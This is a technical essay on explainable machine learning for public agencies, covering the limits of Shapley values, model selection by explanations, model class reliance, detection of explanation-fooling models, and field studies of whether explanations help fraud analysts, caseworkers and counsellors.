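Exact explanations can be used to check attributions. A fact is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that even exactly calculated Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant facts and none to relevant ones.

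Suppose a benefits office uses a model that flags claimants who have a job and a missing payslip, or no job and an open bank query. The model does not flag a claimant who has a job, all the payslips and an open bank query. Having a job and complete payslips guarantees this result. The bank query is irrelevant because the model uses it only for people without jobs.

If all eight combinations of the three facts are equally likely, half of all claims get a flag. The Shapley values are −1/4 for the job, −3/8 for the payslips and +1/8 for the bank query. The query gets credit because half of the orders reveal it before the job, and in those orders it adds 1/4 to the probability of a flag. Switching from path-dependent to interventional values would not remove this credit, because the three inputs are independent.

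The reverse error occurs for a claimant who has a job, a missing payslip and an open bank query, and whose claim is flagged. The job gets a Shapley value of zero because its effects in different orders cancel out, even though "has a job and a missing payslip" is one of the two minimal explanations for the flag.

Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 possible yes/no models with four yes/no inputs. In 99.7 percent of them, at least one case had an irrelevant input with a non-zero value. In 62 percent, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because each model has 16 cases and is counted if even one fails. At most about 10 percent of all cases had the ranking error. In small decision trees trained on six public datasets, mostly artificial logic puzzles, the share of cases with that error ranged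 from 3 to 59 percent.

The +1/8 correctly measures how the expected outcome changes as facts come to light in random order. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) therefore go too far in *Explainability is NOT a Game* when they argue that Shapley values do not deserve trust as explanations if their ranking of the inputs can be shown to be inadequate. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an attribution method describes a mathematical property of the model, and the step from that property to "importance" needs justifying.

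Relevance also has a weakness, because it is all or nothing. A fact that could change the decision only in one very unlikely combination of circumstances counts as relevant, just like a fact that decides most cases. Shapley values would rank the two very differently, which is usually what a developer looking for the main influences on a model would want. This disagreement doesn't arise in the late-filing example, because the move doesn't matter under either the interventional values or the logical explanation.

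The criticism is serious for a caseworker, though. A caseworker who saw the open bank query listed as a factor might spend a morning on it, although closing it would not change the model's output for this claimant. Running the model once with the query closed would show this.

Another option is to keep Shapley's formula but change what it divides. Let v(S) be 1 if the facts in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they do not. For the claimant without a flag, the job and the payslips get 1/2 each and the bank query gets zero. For the claimant with the flag, the missing payslip gets 2/3, and the job and the bank query get 1/6 each. These values respect relevance in both cases, but computing each v(S) requires a solver, so the solver's limits on model size apply. Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that any definition of Shapley values that respects relevance could be fast to compute, even for the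 fairly simple logical circuits they studied.

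## Using explanations to choose among candidate models

An agency that can explain its models accurately can also use the explanations before launch to choose among models that predict about equally well. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office has enough staff to review 500 claims a quarter and tests four models on the same past quarter.

| Model | Type | Claims with errors among the top 500 | Precision at capacity |
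|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gradient boosting | 210 | 0.42 |
| B | Random forest | 205 | 0.41 |
| C | Explainable boosting machine | 205 | 0.41 |
| D | Scorecard | 195 | 0.39 |

### What the precision figures can settle

With 500 cases, a precision of about 0.41 has a standard error of √(0.41 × 0.59 / 500) = 0.022. If the office treated the four results as separate samples, the difference between A and D would have a standard error of 0.022 × √2 = 0.031, slightly more than the difference itself. Two equally good models would differ by at least as much as A and D about a third of the time.

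The lists overlap, though, so the results are not separate samples, and only the names that two lists don't share can show a difference between the models. Suppose A and D share 400 names, 170 of them with errors. Of the 100 names that appear only on A's list, 40 have errors, compared with 25 of the 100 that appear only on D's. The standard error of that 15-error gap is about 6.6, and equally good models would produce a gap at least this large only about one time in 40. This paired comparison is more precise because it removes the chance variation that the two models share.

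It still doesn't show whether A is better than B. If they also share 400 names with 170 errors, their remaining names contain 40 and 35 errors, and equally good models would differ by that much nearly half the time. Four models also form six pairs, so a large gap in one pair is less surprising than it would be if the office had planned to compare only that pair. At this stage the office has some reason to drop D but no good reason to prefer A to B or C.

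### A procedure for the choice

The office could then proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone sees an explanation, write down how much precision the office would give up for a better model on other grounds. Sort the inputs into those that may count against a claimant, those that may not, and those that need a justification.
2. Explain all the candidates on the same claims, using the same method, background data and output scale.
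3. Investigate any input that ranks high for one model but not for the others, or that experienced staff can't make sense of. Find out when staff fill in the field and why, then retrain the model without it.
4. Test the repaired models on a later period that played no part in the choice.
5. Record the candidates, their results, the rejected inputs and the reason for the final choice.

The order matters for the first step because people can nearly always find a justification for an input once they like the model that uses it. The fourth step corrects for the tendency of the model with the best test result to look better than it is. If the office tested four equally good models on separate samples of 500, the one with the best result would look, on average, 2.3 points better than it really was. Overlapping lists reduce this effect but do not remove it.

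In the example, the procedure might turn out like this.

| Model | What the explanations showed | What the office found | Precision in a later quarter, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The number of notes on the file ranked first | Reviewers add notes after they open a claim | 0.38 |
| B | The local office ranked third | One office had reviewed its claims more thoroughly than the others | 0.39 |
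| C | Writing in a foreign language raised the score | The office had ruled this input out in advance | 0.40 |
| D | Nothing unexpected | – | 0.39 |

A did better than D in the paired comparison on old records because it used notes that have not yet been written when a live claim is assessed. Testing A on finished files from a later quarter would not have exposed this leak, because those files also contain the notes. An explanation can therefore reveal a fault that repeated accuracy tests miss.

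### Can people spot the worse model?

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a simulated user could judge models from explanations of individual predictions. In *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers* (2019), Zhang, Yang and colleagues repeated the part of the test in which the user chooses between two models, with models that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative.

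The researchers added ten artificial inputs to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each input appeared in 10 percent of the reviews of one class and 20 percent of the other, so it seemed useful for telling the classes apart. In the test data, it appeared in 10 percent of both classes and was useless. They then trained pairs of random forests, with 30 trees each, until they had two whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 percent but whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percent, too little to show which forest was better.

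The simulated user looked at explanations of some validation cases, distrusted predictions that relied on artificial inputs, and chose the forest with fewer distrusted predictions. With random explanations, it chose correctly about half the time. The researchers' own method adds pairs of inputs to LIME's linear model. It did about as well as LIME, and both did better than a method that removes the most influential inputs one by one.

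This shows that the explanations contained enough information to identify the worse forest. But the simulated user knew exactly which inputs were artificial, and getting that kind of knowledge is the hard part. A benefits office, for example, has to ask to find out that reviewers write most of the notes after opening a claim.

Real people have to rely on what looks sensible. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how much this matters. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. The researchers used neural networks that answer questions about a short passage, and explained each answer by highlighting the ten words that contributed most to it.

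In one experiment, 48 crowd workers saw two models' highlighted words side by side and chose the model they expected to perform better. One model was good. The other was either plainly bad, trained to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared, or mediocre, scoring about 20 points lower on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers tried two methods of choosing which words to highlight.

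| Comparison | Simple gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model against plainly bad model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Good model against mediocre model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

People recognized the bad model with either simple gradients or integrated gradients. When both models looked plausible, people still did well with simple gradients but were close to guessing with integrated gradients. In about half of their comments on integrated gradients there, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that those words may describe the model more faithfully, so these results don't show that simple gradients are the better explanation.

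A separate experiment in the same study had somewhat encouraging results. People tried to predict what the plainly bad model would answer. Without explanations, they were right 16 percent of the time, even though they saw the model's real answer after each question. With highlighted words, they were right 58 or 69 percent of the time, depending on the method.

Unlike crowd workers reading encyclopedia passages, an agency's analysts can study hundreds of cases and look up how colleagues record a field. The result probably still applies to them in that near-equal candidates will often all look plausible. An office should therefore expect little from a meeting where people look at charts and say which model they trust. Checking where each input came from depends less on impressions.

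### How much a good model has to rely on an input

When the explanations reveal an unwelcome input, the office needs to know whether it could manage without it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, answer this by measuring an input's importance in every near-equal model instead of just one. They start with a version of permutation importance that they call model reliance:

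reliance of model f on an input = (error of f after shuffling the input) ÷ (error of f before)

A value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error, and 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range of this value across the near-equal models, from lowest to highest.

The late-filing example shows why a range is useful. The best model in that example uses only the filing date and has a squared error of 0.200. A second model gives 0.6 to claimants who moved and filed late, 0.4 to those who did only one of these, and 0.2 to the rest. Its scores match the first model's for 80 of the 100 claimants and differ by 0.2 for the other 20, so its error is 0.200 + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.208.

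| | Model that uses filing only | Model that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Reliance on late filing | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Reliance on moving | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Score of the late filer who moved | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Interventional Shapley value of late filing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Interventional Shapley value of moving | 0 | 0.10 |

The late filer gets the same score from both models but for different reasons, and each set of reasons correctly describes its own model. If the office accepts a margin of 0.01, both models qualify. No model without the filing date qualifies, because the best of them has an error of 0.226. Every model within the margin therefore has to use the filing date, but the office can avoid using moving with almost no increase in error.

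Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Using data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, they considered a flexible family of models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They treated models as near-equal if their error was within a margin of about 10 percent. Shuffling race and sex together would multiply the error of any near-equal model by 1.00 to 1.56, an increase of at most 56 percent. For age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61.

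The researchers conclude that race and sex, or unrecorded inputs that stand in for them, play somewhere between no role and a modest role in COMPAS. This assumes that at least one model in the family relies on them as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. The lower end of the range is more useful to an agency building its own model. A value of 1.00 means that a model with nearly the same accuracy can do without the information in the race and sex columns, so the agency could not defend using them on grounds of accuracy, though other inputs could still stand in for them.

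As with ordinary permutation importance, the office should shuffle overlapping inputs together. Otherwise the lower end of each input's range can be 1 even if every good model needs one of them. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which measures the information that only one input supplies by shuffling it among people who match on every other input. With many inputs, few people match exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the result with extra assumptions.

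Finding the two ends of the range requires searching all the near-equal models, which is hard for complicated families. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) solves this for small trees by listing every near-equal tree, which makes the exact range easy to find. *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (Smith, Mansilla and Goulding, NeurIPS 2020) provides a method for forests, and one of the conference's reviewers noted that its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem. An office that uses boosting can at least train a few dozen near-equal models and report the range it finds, as long as it says that the true range may be wider.

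### Keeping only the rankings that good models share

Model class reliance describes inputs across all cases. For a single case, *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting that one input matters more than another only if every near-equal model agrees. If the models disagree, the two inputs stay unranked. The result is a partial order, shown as a diagram with some inputs above others.

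They illustrate the problem with artificial data in which the outcome depends on the first two inputs in the same way, less on a third and not at all on a fourth. They trained five accurate neural networks and explained one case in which the first two inputs had the same value. Averaging the networks gave the first input a Shapley value of 3.90 and the second 4.65, which wrongly suggests that the second matters more. Four of the networks ranked the second input higher. The fifth ranked the first higher, and it was the second most accurate of the five, so there was no good reason to disregard it. The partial order places both inputs above the third, and the third above the fourth, but does not rank the first two against each other.

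The office's margin determines which rankings all the near-equal models share. Among models that add an effect for moving to an effect for late filing, all those with an error less than 0.008 above the best rank late filing first for our late filer. Once the margin exceeds 0.008, some near-equal models rank moving first, so the diagram no longer orders the two. A wide margin can remove every ranking from the diagram, and an analyst who wants firm conclusions may be tempted to pick a narrow one. This is another reason to set the margin in advance.

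Laberge and colleagues cover additive models, kernel methods and random forests, but not boosting. They suggest that users rank the unranked pairs using their own knowledge of the subject. That is reasonable for someone studying what drives errors in benefit claims, but it would be wrong in a letter to a claimant, because the claimant is entitled to know how the model that produced the score worked, and the other candidate models did not affect that score.

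### Does the type of model determine the reasons?

The largest comparison of near-equal models, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026), covered three boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression, all trained on 24 public datasets. It kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68 percent of the total, and compared the models' SHAP values for each case. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons and below 0.3 in 18 percent.

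Agreement depended on the type of model. The boosting programs agreed with each other most, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.73. The random forest's correlation with them was about 0.6, and the logistic regression's with any of the tree ensembles was about 0.4. On the COMPAS data, the leading reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression.

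Thackshanaramana concludes that models with identical predictions can have different explanations and that the type of model causes the difference. The first claim needs qualifying, because only the predicted labels are identical. Two models can both label a person high risk when one gives a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. Interventional Shapley values depend only on a model's scores and the background data, so two models that gave the same score to every possible record would also have the same values. If the values differ with the same background data, the models must score some records differently, and they may well select different people under a top-k rule.

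The second half has a methodological problem because the study used TreeSHAP for the ensembles and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the algorithm changed along with the type of model. If the two algorithms filled in missing inputs differently or worked on different scales, that would account for some of the gap. The study also ran KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples per case, which is plenty for the seven inputs in COMPAS but very few for the dataset with 856 inputs. That dataset was among those with the most disagreement.

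Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five of the datasets with LIME, which treats every model alike. The average correlation was 0.66 between two tree ensembles and 0.58 between an ensemble and the logistic regression, a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.26 under SHAP. This suggests that the change of SHAP algorithm contributed to the larger gap. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of a linear approximation, which would make any two models look more alike. That may be part of the reason, but the results can't separate the two explanations.

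The study's central result comes from a controlled experiment on 20 datasets. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that randomness in training explains none of the difference. But the models used default settings, under which XGBoost uses all the cases and all the inputs for every tree. Changing the seed then has no effect, so the experiment probably compared each model with a copy of itself. XGBoost and LightGBM had a correlation of only 0.73, although both are boosting programs.

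Even with these objections, an office that picks a forest over a boosted model for a tiny gain in precision may be changing the reasons that many people will get. The forests averaged 81.8 percent accuracy and the boosted models 82.3 to 82.7 percent, and TreeSHAP explained all of them. Their explanations still agreed only moderately, though part of the disagreement may come from scale, since TreeSHAP usually explains boosted models in log-odds and forests in probabilities. The two models' top three inputs differed in at least one place in 77 percent of all comparisons. That is a strict test, and only 8 percent of the pairs had no top-three input in common.

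More data removes some of the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) took five public datasets and trained the best three types of model for each on samples of increasing size. The models' SHAP values differed a great deal with fewer than 128 training cases and became more alike as the samples grew. Combining several models' predictions often increased agreement further. An office with only 100 confirmed errors should therefore not read much into the difference between two candidate models' explanations. But more data won't remove every difference, because it can't make an additive model represent an interaction.

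Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation over all pairs of candidate models. When the score was above 0.7 for four of the models, the fifth agreed with them 89 percent of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed only 34 percent of the time. The thresholds came from the same data as these results, so they may not hold elsewhere. The score is an easy way to find the people whose reasons depend most on which model the office chooses, and the office could study those cases before deciding. Thackshanaramana also advises against giving any single model's explanation as the official reason when the score is low. That advice confuses agreement between models with the accuracy of an explanation, because a rejected model's disagreement does not make the chosen model's explanation false.

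### Detecting an explanation that hides an input

Choosing a model by its explanations is reliable only if the explanations are accurate, and a supplier may have an interest in making a model look harmless. One known attack combines a discriminatory model with a non-discriminatory one and adds a switch that detects the artificial records LIME and SHAP create. The switch sends those records to the non-discriminatory model and real people's records to the discriminatory one. The explanations then show an irrelevant input, called a foil, as the main reason for the decisions.

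Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, designed AXE to judge explanations using only real records. For each case it works as follows:

1. Take the n inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k real cases that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for this case from its decisions for those k cases.

The AXE score is the share of cases for which the prediction is right. Suppose the benefits office flags late filers, n is 1, and k is large enough to include everyone with the same value. If the explanations rank late filing first, the prediction is always right and the score is 100 percent. If they rank moving first, the prediction is right for the 40 movers who filed late and the 40 non-movers who filed on time, and the score is 80 percent.

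Rawal and colleagues also explain why the usual agreement measures are poor tools for comparing models. For a linear model, researchers often treat the weights as the true explanation and check whether a method ranks the inputs in the same order. A model with weights of 0.99 and 0.98 uses both inputs about equally, while one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 nearly ignores the second. Any explanation that ranks the first input higher, with both signs right, gets a perfect score for both models, so the score doesn't show a difference that matters when choosing between them.

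A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), tested AXE on ten manipulated models that decided by race or sex alone, using German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on crime in American communities. For every model, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named race or sex than to those that named a foil. On COMPAS, the scores for a model built to fool LIME with one foil were 99 and 74 percent respectively. A measure that changes the supposedly important inputs and watches the output failed for three of the ten models, and one that changes the supposedly unimportant inputs failed for seven. Both measures use artificial records, so the models' switch misleads them as it does LIME.

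Ten successes out of ten is impressive, but the task was easy in one respect because each model used only one input. If sex were one of 30 inputs and only slightly shifted the score, an explanation that left it out might predict the decisions almost as well as one that included it. The researchers also wrote the competing explanations by hand, including the true one. An auditor would have to think of testing sex and would need data on it.

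AXE's deeper limitation, illustrated by the 80 percent score for moving, is that it gives high scores to inputs that help predict the model's decisions, whether or not the model uses them. If nearly all late filers had moved, moving would score almost as high as late filing. AXE therefore can't show which of two closely related inputs a model relies on, but changing one of them and rerunning the model can. AXE also ignores the sign and size of each attribution. It is most useful as a second check when an agency can only send records to a supplier's system. An agency that holds the complete model can look for the switch directly.

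### Good reasons and presentable ones

Choosing a model by its explanations can go wrong even when the developer is honest. A developer who trains 50 near-equal models will probably find one whose top inputs all sound reasonable, but that model may still treat people much as the others do.

In Thackshanaramana's census example, XGBoost and logistic regression agreed on the income class of 200 people but gave different leading reasons. XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An agency that did not want to list sex as a reason could pick XGBoost, but XGBoost can still learn a person's sex from "relationship", because its possible values include "husband" and "wife".

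Someone who wants to mislead auditors can train a second model that closely imitates an unfair model's decisions but has fair-looking explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes research on this method. It works even when the decisions are public, as long as the auditors rely on post-hoc explanations and do not inspect the model itself.

An agency can still consider the models' reasons rather than simply take the model with the highest precision. When no one can tell which of two models is more accurate, choosing by a difference in the third decimal place of precision is no more neutral than choosing by the agency's values. The agency may properly prefer a model that uses facts claimants can check and correct, or one that needs less personal information. It may also prefer one that caseworkers can read in full, for the reasons that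 favour simple models generally. It may refuse to count language against anyone, even if this lowers precision, provided it has openly decided how much precision it is willing to lose.

These preferences are about what the model does. To test a preference, the office can ask whether it would still want the model if nobody saw the explanations. It would still have reason to prefer a model that uses correctable facts, because a claimant with a wrong entry benefits even if the explanations go unseen. A preference for "relationship" over "sex" fails this test if both models select the same people.

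The office in the first example can apply this test to model C, which it retrained without the language field. Suppose people who write in a foreign language make 10 percent of all claims, and that they had 110 of the 500 places on C's list before the change and have 102 after it. Removing the field improved the explanation much more than it changed the selection, probably because other inputs, such as recent changes of address, carry much of the same information. The office should then compare precision, the share of selected claims that contain errors, between the two groups. If it is 40 percent in both, the model is about equally good at finding errors in both groups. If it is 25 percent for foreign-language claims and 44 percent for the rest, the office is reviewing many foreign-language claimants for little result, which a list of acceptable reasons would have hidden.

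In the later test, C and the scorecard, D, were one point apart, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The office could reasonably choose D because caseworkers can add up its points by hand, or C for the extra detail of its curves. Whichever it chooses, it should keep the other model's scores on file, because a claimant whom only one model would have selected may have grounds for appeal.

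## Whether explanations help caseworkers decide

Once a benefits office has chosen a model, it can show caseworkers the claimant's file alone, the file and the model's score, or the file, the score and an explanation. To find out what the explanation adds, the office has to compare the second option with the third. Suppose caseworkers decide correctly 70 percent of the time with the file alone and 78 percent of the time with the score, whether or not they also see an explanation. The explanation then does not improve accuracy, but an office that compared only the first and third options would wrongly attribute the eight-point gain to it.

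In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) find that a well-known test of SHAP did not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model's score. Five anaesthetists looked for signs that a patient's blood oxygen would drop during surgery, either with no model or with a model's score and explanations. They did better with the score and explanations, but were never tested with the score alone, so the score may account for all of the improvement.

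The comparison should also use results the agency cares about, such as errors found, harm prevented and time spent. Staff can like an explanation that doesn't improve any of these. Bell and colleagues' survey on readable models measured how well people could predict a model's output, but staff can do this well without making better decisions.

### Three fraud analysts and three explanation methods

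Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations helped three professional fraud analysts review payments to an online retailer. A variant of a random forest scored each payment, and the analysts decided those whose scores were too uncertain for an automatic decision. They reviewed 200 payments with the transaction details only, then 200 with the score as well, then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed six of the model's 111 inputs, in red if they raised suspicion and in green if they lowered it. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

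| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments blocked | Average time | Agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
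| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

With the score, the analysts were 25 percent faster but barely more accurate than chance. Explanations restored much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues sized the explanation samples to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of five.

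The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when analysts always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. LIME had the highest kappa, but it is based on a few dozen payments at most, because only about an eighth of each sample was reviewed by all three analysts. Agreement is also of little value when the answers are wrong, and with LIME the analysts still missed 73 percent of the fraud. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 inputs, and one of those appeared for nearly 90 percent of payments. The analysts found LIME less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two methods.

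The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order so that they could get used to each new kind of information. Some of the gain in speed may therefore come from practice.

### The same analysts with a realistic task

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods. They matched the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15 percent, and used 500 payments for each condition. Analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The researchers also added two placebo explanations, one that listed inputs at random and one that listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

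Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose after talking to the analysts, it is

lost revenue = (3 × missed fraud + 0.8 × blocked genuine payments) ÷ (4 × all genuine payments)

where each term is a total in dollars. A genuine payment counts four times because the customer will probably spend another three times as much later. Blocking one costs 0.8 times its value, from a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the later ones.

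If all payments were the same size, approving them all would be 85 percent accurate and lose (3 × 15) ÷ (4 × 85) = 13 percent of the revenue. The analysts were less accurate than that in every condition but lost less money.

| What the analysts saw | Lost revenue | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
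| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment. The researchers counted ten extra minutes for each payment referred to a senior colleague, so about 22 of the 28 seconds come from fewer referrals. The explanations didn't significantly change lost revenue, and two of the three made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations, so we have no sign that the content of the explanations mattered.

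The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and of 27 to 36 percent with a real explanation. They could tell the placebos from real explanations and rated them poorly, but their decisions were no worse with the placebos. An agency that had asked only for the analysts' opinions would have concluded that the explanations helped them decide.

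The explanations may even have done harm. Each condition included about 75 fraudulent payments, and the share caught fell from 49 percent with the score to around 40 percent with an explanation. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in six, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out harm.

### Which changes altered the conclusion

The first study's main finding was that analysts decide most accurately without any help from the model, but this depended on the study's artificial mix of payments. If we apply its error rates to a mix with 15 percent fraud, accuracy is 77 percent with the details only, 72 percent with the score, and 78 to 80 percent with an explanation.

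The mix doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the score still comes last in this calculation but improved accuracy in the second study. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts did worse in the first study because they expected less fraud than they were shown. That study's smaller samples or its lack of a way to refer payments might also be responsible. The researchers changed all of these at once, so nobody can separate their effects.

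With the score, the analysts' accuracy rose by nearly six points, but lost revenue, the new cost measure, fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. The score mostly helped them block fewer genuine payments, a mistake that costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

The two studies conflict less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Their paper says Jesus and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither study gives good evidence that explanations improved decisions.

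Both studies are about commercial fraud and involve the same three people. A fraud analyst spends about a minute on a payment, and the card's owner will usually complain if it was fraudulent, whereas a caseworker may spend much longer on a file and never learn whether the decision was right. The analysts also saw only payments with uncertain, mid-range scores, while an agency with limited staff sends its caseworkers the cases with the highest scores. I don't expect the effects to be the same size for caseworkers, and explanations could plausibly help more when staff have time to check them.

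The lessons about method do carry over. An agency should test with a realistic share of bad cases, weigh mistakes by their consequences, include a placebo, and give little weight to how confident staff feel. The interviews are also useful. The analysts wanted explanations they could quickly check against the rest of the record, and one stopped using explanations that made no sense.

### Child welfare workers with an unexplained score

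Public-sector trials have mostly compared the first two arrangements. In child protection, the potential gain from better selection of reports to investigate is large. *Better Together?* (2025) found that most California children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a risk score, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had access to the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. The trial is strong evidence that a score can help, because it measured what happened to the children, but it did not measure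 the effect of any explanation.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, show how staff respond to a risk score without an explanation. They studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports to investigate. For some reports, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after its first discussion. The score predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years.

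The model was a lasso regression with 460 inputs, not a tree ensemble. A lasso adds up weighted inputs and sets many of the weights to zero, so the county could have listed each input's exact contribution without TreeSHAP. The screen showed only the score and how often children with each score had been placed in care.

The scores came without reasons, so the workers made up their own. Some attributed high scores to alcohol or to the parents' criminal records, although the model had no data on criminal records. Another worker guessed that a family would score 8, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". Workers accepted scores without question when they matched their own view, and found scores in the middle of the range of little use. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both scores were high.

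A list of the main inputs would have corrected the mistake about criminal records. But it would not have answered the workers' best objection, which was correct, that the score ignored the report in front of them. An attribution covers only what the model uses, so it can't show that a child's injury is missing from the calculation. A fixed line on the screen listing the important facts the model leaves out might be more useful than a ranking of the facts it includes. The county had covered this in a three-hour training session, but some workers admitted they hadn't read the materials.

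Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between the scores and the teams' decisions, which they take as a sign that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. It may also mean that the scores measured something different from what the workers were judging. If both had reflected the same danger, cases with high scores would have been investigated more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate link, and it comes from one county soon after the tool was introduced.

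### What Estonian counsellors do with their list of factors

Estonia's employment service shows its staff the reasons behind predictions from OTT, a tool that uses a random forest trained on five years of records. *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (Leinuste, 2021) gives an example of the display, with a 36 percent chance of moving into work (labelled "very low"), an 18 percent chance of later returning to unemployment, and the main factors behind the assessment. Before OTT, counsellors had to weigh around 45 indicators by hand. Some have as many as 320 clients and about 20 minutes for each, so a quick summary could save them a lot of reading.

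The service piloted OTT in five offices in 2020 and gave it to all counsellors that October. Six months later, it held seminars to learn how they used it. Leinuste reports that knowledge was "patchy" and that the user manual had not been enough. According to OECD's *OTT2* (2026), newer staff used the tool more than experienced ones, and the service attributes this to building the tool without counsellors.

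Counsellors have to give feedback on OTT's assessments, which could expose mistakes in the model. *Augmenting public sector data-driven decision support systems with expert knowledge*, a University of Tartu thesis, provides some evidence that building caseworkers' knowledge into OTT's model improves its predictions for new cases.

Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who checks whether public bodies respect people's rights, also examined OTT. Õiguskantsler's *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025) reports that the Chancellor and advisers visited two offices and watched ten staff members advise 18 people. Counsellors saw ten factors for each jobseeker and made the final decision themselves. The Chancellor found no violation of rights but asked the service to explain its use of OTT more clearly on its website. The visits can't show whether the ten factors lead to better advice,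 because nobody compared counsellors who saw the factors with counsellors who saw only the probability.

The successor, OTT2, updates its estimates as circumstances change, for example when a jobseeker completes training or misses an activity, and shows how the main factors change too. The OECD reports that OTT is over 95 percent accurate and expects OTT2, now being piloted, to exceed 98 percent, but it is unclear what these figures measure. If the 36 percent estimate in Leinuste's example is sound, even the best yes/no forecast for people with that estimate will be wrong 36 percent of the time.

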